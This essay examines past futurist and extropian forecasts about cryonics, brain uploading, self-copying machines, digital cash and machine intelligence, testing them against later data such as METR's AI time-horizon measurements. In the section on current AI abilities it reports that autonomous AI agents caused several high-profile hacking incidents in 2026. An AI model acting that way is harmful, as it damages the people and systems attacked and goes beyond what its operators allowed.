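Cryonics costs money, and Merkle's table leaves out the probability that it succeeds. For it to work, the frozen brain must preserve whatever makes up the person, someone must invent a way to revive it, and the company must keep it cold until then. Merkle joked that a proper clinical trial would freeze a group of patients and wait 150 years. Even if the science works perfectly, a cryonics company with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has about a 22 per cent chance of lasting that long.

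FM-2030, one of the seven forecasters, chose his name because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. He died in 2000 and is now in one of Alcor's cryonics tanks in Arizona. SCENARIO Magazine's *The Zombie Futurist* (2020) gives 2030 as the year planned for his revival, but nobody has a way to revive him.

Preservation itself has improved. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation gave a prize for a method that preserved a pig's whole brain so well that its connections were visible under an electron microscope. The method uses a chemical that fixes the tissue permanently, so it is not much use to people who hope to wake up in the same body, though it might suit those who hope to be uploaded.

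### How far has brain mapping come?

The FAQ's argument for uploading starts from the claim that the connections between neurons hold a person's memories, beliefs and desires. If so, a scan of those connections would contain enough information to build a working model of the person. Krieger and colleagues also described a gradual method, in which tiny computers replace the neurons one by one while the person stays conscious. They expected an uploaded mind to run hundreds or thousands of times faster than a brain.

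Biologists published a map of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire project published one of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. Between those two maps, the number of neurons doubled every 4.3 years on average. If that rate continued, a map of a human brain, using the FAQ's figure of 100 billion neurons, would appear in about 2108.

Counting connections gives a much earlier date. The worm has about 7,000, and in 2025 the MICrONS project mapped about 523 million in a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. The number mapped therefore doubled every 2.4 years, and at that rate would reach the FAQ's 100 trillion in about 2067. Both dates come from only two points, and counting connections instead of neurons makes the date 41 years earlier, which is an example of Chislenko's problem of which quantity to follow.

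A map of a brain's wiring is also not enough to reproduce a mind. Biologists have had the worm's wiring for forty years and still cannot derive all of its behaviour from it. The wiring shows which cells connect, but not everything about how strongly they affect each other or how those effects change as the animal learns. The FAQ noted that a model would have to change its own connections, but did not estimate how much harder this would be than scanning.

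### What about machines that eat asteroids?

A machine that could mine an asteroid and build copies of itself would make space cheap, because people would have to launch only the first one. Davis (1998), in *Errata Re*, pointed the Extropians list to a 1995 paper by Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt, whose work had inspired a magazine article about robots that would reproduce and build solar panels. In a 1995 *Wired* interview reproduced by Elon University, Moravec imagined companies sending a small "seed colony" of robots into space. If a company went bankrupt, its robots would carry on unsupervised as superintelligent wildlife.

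Krieger and colleagues thought that even a machine able to make 99 per cent of itself would have dramatic economic effects. The missing 1 per cent matters more in space than on Earth. Suppose a 100-tonne machine in space copies itself, and the number of machines doubles every year. After 20 years the machines weigh about 100 million tonnes, and people on Earth have had to send about a million tonnes of parts. To cut that to 100 tonnes, the machines would have to make 99.9999 per cent of their own mass. The last fraction probably includes computer chips, which are among the hardest things to make.

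The grade for the "asteroid eater" forecast therefore depends on whether a machine with imported chips counts as reproducing. This hardly matters so far, because no machine has yet turned asteroid material into another machine. NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft did bring 121.6 grams of the asteroid Bennu back to Earth in 2023.

Some people still think the technology is near, as the title of *Self-replicating probes are imminent* suggests. The paper revives the argument that any capable species will build self-copying probes because they are the cheapest way to explore the galaxy. On this argument, there are probably no other such species, since nobody has seen a probe in the solar system. But the absence of probes could also mean that they are much harder to build than they look, which would be a reason to expect ours later.

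### How should anyone grade these dates?

Newer forecasts still expect similar technologies soon. Clark (2025), in *The A.I. Futures Project*, lists dates from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The scenario puts a cure for ageing and the first uploaded human brain in late 2028, and Drexler's self-copying machines in 2035. The reasoning has changed, though, because in Clark's list AI comes first and does the research. Earlier, according to Krieger and colleagues, some people expected nanotechnology to cause the Singularity, and Drexler was reportedly predicting that this would happen much sooner than 2035.

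| Forecast | Date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stine, 1961: nearly infinite speed | 1982 | Wrong |
| Stine, 1961: no death except by accident for people born after 2000 | None | Wrong if it means everyone |
| Drexler, 1987: Genie Machine | 2007, at the latest 2027 | Central date wrong, widest range still open |
| FAQ: nanotechnology, earliest date | 2002 to 2010 | Has not arrived, but "could" makes this hard to grade |
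| FAQ: nanotechnology, author's guess | 2012 to 2025 | Wrong |
| FM-2030's revival | 2030 | Still ahead |
| *AI 2027*: cure for ageing, uploaded brain | 2028 | Still ahead |
| *AI 2027*: self-copying machines | 2035 | Still ahead |

A date alone is little evidence of how confident the forecaster was. Two people might both have answered "2015" in 1995, one because she was nearly certain it would happen by then and the other because he thought the chance was just over half. Nobody can tell from their answers alone which of them made the bigger mistake.

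Robin Hanson presented a solution in *Extropy* as "Idea Futures". People would trade coupons that pay a dollar if a claim proves true, so a price of 20 cents would mean that traders give the claim about a 20 per cent chance. By issue 16, Duane Hewitt was describing a web version, the play-money game later known as the Foresight Exchange. Anyone can use a claim's price to score the forecast. One common method squares the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a price of 20 cents scores 0.04 and a price of 80 cents scores 0.64.

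Prices are less reliable for distant events. If traders can earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, a coupon that is certain to pay a dollar in 30 years is worth only 23 cents today. Play-money markets have a similar problem, since players who want to climb the rankings do better with bets that finish soon. Still, Hanson was early, and companies such as Kalshi and Polymarket now run large prediction markets with real money.

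### Why did digital money arrive?

The circle's most successful forecast was about money. In *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash*, Finney warned in 1993 that credit-card companies and other businesses were building up records of people's lives, and that combining the databases would reveal even more. He wanted electronic money that people could spend without creating such records. According to *Digital Cash*, about half the articles in the 1995 issue with the seven forecasts dealt with the subject, and its cover showed a banknote for "Fifteen Hayeks", after the economist Friedrich Hayek. In the next issue, Szabo wrote about smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out.

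The Monetary Future's *Introduction to Digital Cash* (2009) credits Mark Grant, one of the contributors, with foreseeing a struggle with governments and police over anonymous money. One example of that struggle came in 2022, when the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where digital coins came from.

Bitcoin appeared in 2009, and Finney received the first payment made with it. It differed somewhat from what he had described. The early designs usually relied on a bank that issued the coins but could not trace them. Bitcoin needs no bank, but it records every payment in public, and investigators can often work out who made it. The extropians were right that digital money would become important, but it has been less private than they expected.

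Former members sometimes claim more than this. In a comment on Roots of Progress, one of the institute's two founders writes that people in the community "created Bitcoin, developed AI and neural nets, and many other things". Nobody has established who created Bitcoin, though Tabarrok thinks all the likely candidates were extropians. Neural networks are decades older than the movement. Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist writer, makes the more modest claim in Turing Church that the movement anticipated cryptocurrency and smart contracts, which its members explored on the mailing list long before they became mainstream.

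May's point about money helps explain these successes and the failures. A few programmers could write a digital currency at home, test it the same day and give it to anyone who wanted it. They did not need a profitable product at every stage, because each stage cost so little. Each step towards an assembler or a treatment for ageing needs laboratories, materials and years of experiments before anyone knows whether it worked.

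## Did the forecasters' own hopes shape the dates?

Many extropians hoped that cell repair or uploading would save their own lives, and critics suspected that this hope pulled their dates forward.

### The seventieth birthday

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made the charge in a 1993 talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". The roboticist Rodney Brooks described the talk ten years later in a passage that Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* reprints. Maes took everyone she could find who had publicly predicted uploading and compared the date each person gave with the year that person would turn 70. According to Brooks, the years matched for all of them.

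Nobody can check this, because Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, according to Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). The 1993 catalogue of the Ars Electronica festival lists a different piece by her, about building artificial creatures.

The match could also be a coincidence. Vinge and Moravec, for example, were in their forties in 1993. Anyone that age who expects a technology in 25 years will name a year near their seventieth birthday, whether or not they are thinking about death. Separating hope from coincidence requires forecasters of different ages. If hope sets the date, a 30-year-old should predict a wait of 40 years and a 60-year-old a wait of ten.

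The people in this debate did differ in age.

| Forecaster | Year of 70th birthday | Forecast | Compared with the birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | 2014 | Singularity, 2005–2030 | Window includes it |
| Moravec, 1998 | 2018 | Cheap brain-scale hardware, 2020s | 2 to 11 years later |
| Hanson, 1998 | 2029 | Jump in growth, about 2150 | 121 years later |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 2043 | Superintelligence, by about 2033 | 10 years earlier |
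| Yudkowsky, 1999 | 2049 | Self-improving AI, 2020 | 29 years earlier |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2018 | Singularity, 2045 | 27 years later |

These are forecasts of different events, and six people are not a random sample. Still, Bostrom is nearly thirty years younger than Vinge, and Yudkowsky about 35 years younger, so by Maes's rule their dates should be later than his by about as much. But Yudkowsky's date falls inside Vinge's window, and Bostrom's comes three years after it ends.

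Kelly proposed a looser rule and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope in forecasts of other technologies. The "Maes-Garreau Law" holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. When Kelly collected forecasts of the Singularity, about half met this condition, and only if he assumed that the forecasters would live to 100. That is short of "most", even though the assumption lets a 40-year-old's forecast count if it is up to sixty years away. Kelly also offered an explanation other than hope, which is that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death and so place whatever they can imagine before they die.

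Kurzweil's forecasts of lifespan look more like wishful thinking than his date for the Singularity does. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and would add more than a year every year within ten years. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded the records of several well-known futurists, points out that the true gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. If the yearly gain doubles every decade, as Kurzweil's forecast implies, it takes ten years to grow from 0.5 to 1 but 23 years to grow from 0.2 to 1, so the high starting figure alone brought the date forward by 13 years. By 2016 Kurzweil had postponed the date by 18 years, to 2029.

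Kurzweil kept 2029 as his date for a machine that passes the Turing test but moved the date that mattered most to his own survival. Luu found, however, that he rounded up in the same way for computer performance and economic growth. His belief that everything accelerates could explain all three, even if fear of death played no part.

### A test on 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the Maes-Garreau rule on a larger collection of predictions. Two researchers had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median expert's answer when a source reported several opinions. When a forecaster had predicted only partial or superhuman AI, he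 used that date unchanged.

The method used to reduce a forecast to a single year can decide the result. Vinge, writing in 1993, gave a window of 2005 to 2030, which has its midpoint in 2017, 24 years later. His phrase "within thirty years" gives 2023 if it is read as a deadline, or 2008 if it is read as a range starting in 1993 and the midpoint is used. The same essay can therefore put the event 15, 24 or 30 years ahead.

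For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die. Twelve of the dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the estimated death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side, about nine would have come that close by chance. So small an excess is evidence against Maes's version, in which people expect rescue at the last moment. It doesn't test Kelly's version, which allows any date before death.

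Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Experts also disagreed, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala thought this was to be expected, because experts become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody had ever had such feedback about the arrival of AI.

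I. J. Good's own forecasts show the habit. In a review of past AI forecasts, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reports that Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, 16 years later, and in 1970 that an ultraintelligent machine would come in about 24 years, around 1994.

Forecasters can honestly keep putting AI twenty years away, though a cynic would say they choose that gap because it is near enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that nobody will hold them to it. Someone who thinks AI depends on one unpredictable discovery, with a 3.4 per cent chance of being made each year, should always expect an even chance of it within twenty years. But after several decades without the discovery, he should suspect that the yearly chance is lower than he thought. This reasoning doesn't justify moving a date calculated from hardware. The extropian FAQ's guess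 of 2035 was 37 years away in 1998 and should be nine years away now.

Some forecasters also change how far away they place the date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a forecast in 2018 that implied AI would match humans around 2070, and by early 2020 he had moved the date to 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In about two years, his predicted date went from 52 years away to 30.

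The counts in the 2012 paper also warrant some caution. In October 2017 MIRI, the institute that commissioned the data, added a warning that the paper's original findings were based on an error in the data set.

AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, had meanwhile edited the collection. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains that the group removed some entries, including survey results that the original had counted as one person's prediction. In the edited version, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI was −0.017, practically zero. Under Maes's rule, it should be strongly negative. However, the two analyses share most of their data, so an error in the entries could affect both.

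Neither of them tested Maes's claim, which was about uploading. As AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out, human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death, so the rule might fail for AI and still hold for uploading or the Singularity. Nobody seems to have checked whether extropians who had signed up for cryonics gave later dates than people who had not. If hope shaped the forecasts, they should have, because they had less need of a date within their own lifetimes.

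AI Impacts suggests also testing whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. This test would detect hopes of any kind, including those unrelated to the forecaster's own death.

### Who was in the sample?

Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from the edited collection by source. Five were by the earliest AI scientists. Eighteen came from a "relatively tight-knit group of futurists" of the 1990s, who met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat or corresponded with people who did. Another 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three groups account for about 70 per cent of the forecasts.

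The collectors were working for MIRI. Yudkowsky, one of those futurists, had co-founded MIRI, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created. Muehlhauser thought a search among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts.

People who read the same essays and argue on the same list are likely to make the same mistakes, so eighteen of their forecasts are worth much less than eighteen independent ones. Statisticians can estimate how much less. If n forecasts have errors with a correlation of r between each pair, their average is as reliable as the average of

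n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. With 18 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.9. The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, but even a correlation of 0.2 would reduce the eighteen to about four. When several extropians named a date around 2035, their agreement therefore added little to the argument that any one of them could give.

The forecasters were also self-selected. Someone who expected the Singularity in 2400 had little reason to join a mailing list about it. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* describes the same effect among scientists: people who think AI is near are more likely to make a career of it. It estimates that this selection makes experts' dates too early by decades. Researchers who work specifically on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, by anywhere from about five years to at least sixty. Such selection can make a group's average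 date too early even if hope doesn't affect any member's estimate.

### Was Kurzweil right 86 per cent of the time or 7?

Graders disagree widely about how accurate Kurzweil's past predictions were, which makes it hard to judge from his record whether his dates deserve trust. He has claimed an accuracy of 86 per cent. According to an article by his business partner Peter Diamandis, which Luu quotes, 115 of his 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and found four correct out of the 59 he could grade, or 7 per cent. Counting some arguable cases would make it seven out of 62, or 11 per cent.

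The two scores cover different lists, but much of the gap comes from the grading rules. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the last was true. A grader who scored each item separately would give it a quarter of a point. Long predictions do badly under Luu's rule because every part must come true. If a prediction has four independent parts, each with a 75 per cent chance of coming true, all four will come true only 32 per cent of the time.

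Vague wording can also make a prediction too easy to fulfil. Kurzweil predicted that translation machines would be "of much higher quality" by 2019 and in routine use. Luu counted this as correct but called it basically meaningless, since almost any improvement over 1999 would satisfy it. He also refused to grade the prediction that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations a second by 2009. It was technically true, but Kurzweil had not said what kind of calculation he meant.

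Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions, to avoid relying on one person's judgement. They graded 172 of the predictions for 2009 and, in a second exercise, 105 for 2019, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Luu reports that eight people took part in the first exercise and only Armstrong graded every prediction, so Luu thought the results were too sparse for a meaningful score.

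For 2019, 12 per cent of all the grades were "true", but only three of the 105 predictions, or 3 per cent, had an average grade that rounded to "true". Another 32 averaged 4.5 or worse on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Luu prefers the 3 per cent because volunteers could skip predictions, so a total of all the grades gives extra weight to the ones they chose to answer. His figure is harsh, though, because a prediction that four volunteers call true and a fifth calls false averages 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true".

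The same problem arises with forecasts written to be checkable. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) graded ten of its own forecasts from the year before as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20 per cent if partial hits count for nothing, 45 per cent if they count half, and 70 per cent if they count in full. The page tells readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

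Even with generous rules, 86 per cent is hard to believe. Kurzweil expected self-driving cars to be in use on highways by 2009, and household robots to be ubiquitous and reliable by 2019. The predictions Luu marked correct were mostly safe ones, such as that there would be no global economic collapse. They didn't depend on the law of accelerating returns, so their success doesn't support the forecasts based on it.

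Some of the failed predictions came true later. Kurzweil expected computers to make their own art and music by 2019. Luu marked this wrong in 2022, but such programs became common soon afterwards. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser says his impression is that futurists have been much better at judging what is possible than when it will happen, and that they are often too optimistic about the timing. Kurzweil's prediction about art and music fits this pattern.

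People with less personal interest in the outcome have been overconfident too. In the 1960s Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations for the year 2000 and said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. According to Open Philanthropy, about 45 per cent came true, though the wording of the forecasts often made them hard to judge.

### What did better forecasters do differently?

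The other futurists Luu graded did about as badly as Kurzweil. The physicist Michio Kaku, who called Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous", scored 3 per cent, and Patrick Dixon scored highest at 10 per cent. Luu found that they usually applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. They assumed that a powerful technology would solve almost any problem, and they advertised their successes without studying their failures.

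For comparison, Luu chose people he remembered as having been right. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon, scored about 50 per cent on predictions about software, and later said Luu had graded him too kindly. In internal memos from the 1990s, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives foresaw that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. Luu credits their success to detailed knowledge of their industry and a habit of examining past mistakes.

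This comparison is less fair than it looks. Luu picked the good forecasters because he knew they had done well, and Yegge was mostly looking only five to ten years ahead. The economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 out of 23 bets, but he mostly bets against other people's extreme claims. Using that method, he would never have predicted a Singularity until it was almost certain, so a high score doesn't always make a forecaster useful for this question.

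Deep knowledge is also harder to apply to the Singularity than to web browsers, because nobody has experience of building a superintelligence. An engineer in 2000 could, however, have told Kurzweil that processors would soon stop getting faster in the usual way, and Luu says undergraduates were learning this at the time.

Forecasters can at least make their errors easier to study. Rodney Brooks, who recorded Maes's talk, published predictions in 2018 with three kinds of date: "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, and "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 1 January 2050, when he would be 95. His *predictions scorecard* marks predictions as correct, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Ordinary ignorance should produce errors of both kinds, so if a forecaster's errors are mostly too optimistic, hope is a possible cause.

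The nanotechnology and indefinite lifespans that the extropians forecast do not exist yet, so any of their dates that have already proved wrong must have been too early, whether or not hope caused the error.

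## Has machine intelligence kept to the schedule, and can its trend lines now give a date?

Vinge presented his essay at a symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993, so his "within thirty years" ran out at the end of March 2023. Nobody had built a superhuman intelligence by then. The most advanced new system that month was GPT-4, a language model that could pass the American bar exam. By the estimate in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4 had only an even chance of finishing a software task that takes a skilled person three and a half minutes. (METR is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems.)

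In his abstract, Vinge predicted only the "technological means" to create such an intelligence. If someone builds one in 2029 with machines and methods much like those of 2023, a defender could say that the means existed in time. His other forecast, a window of 2005 to 2030, is easier to judge and has four years left. Yudkowsky's date of 2020 has failed, while Bostrom's 2033 and the extropian FAQ's 2035 are still ahead. Until the remaining dates arrive, people can only ask whether AI is improving fast enough to meet them.

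### What can AI systems do now?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed recent advances by date in his lecture *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026). AI systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later. In 2025 they helped to write new mathematical proofs, and more recently Claude Mythos found previously unknown flaws in software. Claude now writes most of the code at Anthropic, and some of Clark's colleagues have stopped writing code. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports that AI agents acting on their own also caused several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026.

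Vinge wrote that as the Singularity approached, automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs and predictions of "true technological unemployment" would finally come true. Programming fits the first part well. The second is harder to judge from Clark's account, because Anthropic expects to hire fewer people for some teams but now finds very experienced staff more valuable.

AI systems do much worse at research that depends on judgement. METR published its latest tests on 20 November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task was to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.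 Even in programming, human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

Companies can train an AI system on millions of problems if a computer can check the answers, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to train a system to choose a good research question, because it may take a year to find out whether the question was worth asking. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that can both solve problems and choose research questions well.

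People also disagree about the schedule because they still use "singularity" in different ways. Clark asks how to get his mind right with "living through the singularity", so he treats it as a process that has already begun. By Vinge's definition it has not happened, because no AI system is better than people at everything that matters for building the next one.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

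In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The share of work also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If research tasks had to be done one after another and AI did 26 per cent of them instantly, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

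METR tried to measure the speed itself. Its researchers spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, used as its main measure Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

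METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. If so, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one without AI, and AI raised it to 1.9 times, a factor of 1.6. Newsroom America's description of AI speeding up progress at Anthropic "by a factor of two" therefore slightly overstates the finding.

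The 1.9 figure is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its competitors may tune their models more closely to the tests. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check.

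Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

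In August Anthropic had described the effect of AI on its research as a large speedup that still fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one indicator in the private version of that document. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company speeds up less than each person's own work does.

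An intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising, and one year of faster progress does not show that it will. If the pace doubled once and stayed there, the next three years would bring as much progress as six years at the old rate. If it doubled every year, they would bring as much as 14 years at the old rate (2 + 4 + 8). METR saw nothing that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

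### Why do informed people disagree about the schedule?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that real progress was running at about 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in its scenario *AI 2027*. After METR's report on Anthropic, the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress was several months ahead of the scenario. He thought that, by a naive extrapolation, fully self-improving AI was less than a year away. He had previously accepted that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress, but he thought the unreleased models' scores ruled out that reading.

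The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks AI is far behind schedule and falling further behind. He used OpenAI and Google data on the work their staff give to AI, which is messier than benchmark tasks. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could handle with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario or METR's chart would suggest.

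Naam's measure is more relevant, because real research is what would have to speed up. But four months is a short period. A quantity that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of 1.5 in that time, and one that doubles every 89 days grows by 2.6, so a few unusual tasks could blur the difference. Anthropic has not released comparable data. METR's report and Naam's data can both be right if AI is improving quickly at well-defined tasks and slowly at other work. The main disagreement would then be about how soon the other work will slow down the well-defined tasks.

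Some forecasters have been too cautious. Zvi notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In March 2026 a member of METR's staff wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made a month earlier seemed much too conservative.

### How does METR measure a time horizon?

METR gives people and AI systems the same software tasks and uses the time that successful people took as a measure of difficulty. It then fits a curve of this kind to each system's results:

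p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here p is the chance that the system succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour at 50 per cent success and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures make b about 1, so the formula gives the model a 20 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI system runs, and the system may finish an hour-long task in a few minutes.

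Fifteen months after METR's first long-running trend for this measure began to look too slow, the horizon had become the measure forecasters most often plotted. It has advantages over a list of milestones. METR publishes its method and data and tests new systems in nearly the same way as old ones, so a forecast from the trend can be proved wrong.

### When would an AI system do a month's work?

In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, or 31 times as long, so reaching it would take about five doublings. METR gives three doubling times for the same chart, depending on the year the fitted trend begins.

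| Start of the fitted trend | Doubling time | Date of a month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

Changing the starting year therefore moves the date by nearly a year and a half. The next table shows how much other changes would delay it.

| Change | Extra doublings | Delay at 89 days each | Delay at 196 days each |
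|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 20 per cent lower | 0.3 | 1 month | 2 months |
| Horizon 2.3 times shorter | 1.2 | 3.5 months | 8 months |
| 80 per cent success instead of 50 | 2 | 6 months | 13 months |
| A working year instead of a month | 3.6 | 10 months | 23 months |

The first row reflects a correction that METR reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The second comes from ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), which examined METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. If those estimates were off by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The third row is based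 on the assumption that the fourfold gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons applies to later systems.

As with the brain estimates of the 1990s, an error in the level matters less than an error in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler's result is therefore reassuring, unless METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks. In that case the doubling time itself could be wrong, and he did not have the data to check.

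METR is most cautious about its longest tasks. Its January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed completing only five of them, and METR estimated how long the rest would take. The suite also had few tasks that the newest systems could not do. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

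Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR replaced its first task suite with a larger one, the estimated time horizon fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although no AI system had improved. That change alone moves the projected date for a month-long horizon from February 2028 to September 2027. METR thinks the new suite is better, but the switch resembles Kurzweil's change of unit, which made his forecasts hard to test.

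William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem with using time horizons to measure progress. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that starts in 2023 or 2024 includes this easy range and might make progress look too fast. But the horizon also rose from one hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every 100 days. That whole rise was above the easy range, so Fithian's finding does not explain most of the recent speed.

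*METR time horizons now 10x/year* gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Companies have been spending a growing share of their computing on reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Once that share is large, it cannot keep growing quickly, and progress should return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The same limit applied to the growing budget in Kurzweil's model.

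So far, the faster trend has done better. Counting from Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 89 days gives a date of April 2026 for a 16-hour horizon, and one of 196 days gives October. METR tested Mythos Preview in March, closer to the April date. This is a fair test of the forecast because the result came afterward, but it is only one result, at the limit of what METR could measure.

### The curve in AI 2027 that reaches infinity

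To get from a month-long horizon to a Singularity, a forecaster needs a threshold at which AI begins to transform AI research. The timeline model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 used a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland, one of the model's two main forecasters, thought this needed a horizon of ten years at 80 per cent success, while the other, Nikola Jurkovic, thought six weeks was enough. Their estimates differ by 6.3 doublings, which would take three and a half years at the slower rate.

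The model included two main types of growth. One was exponential. In the other, which got 40 to 45 per cent of the weight, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last. The first doubling took 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third 3.6, and so on. If T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the reduction, all the doublings together take

T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀/α.

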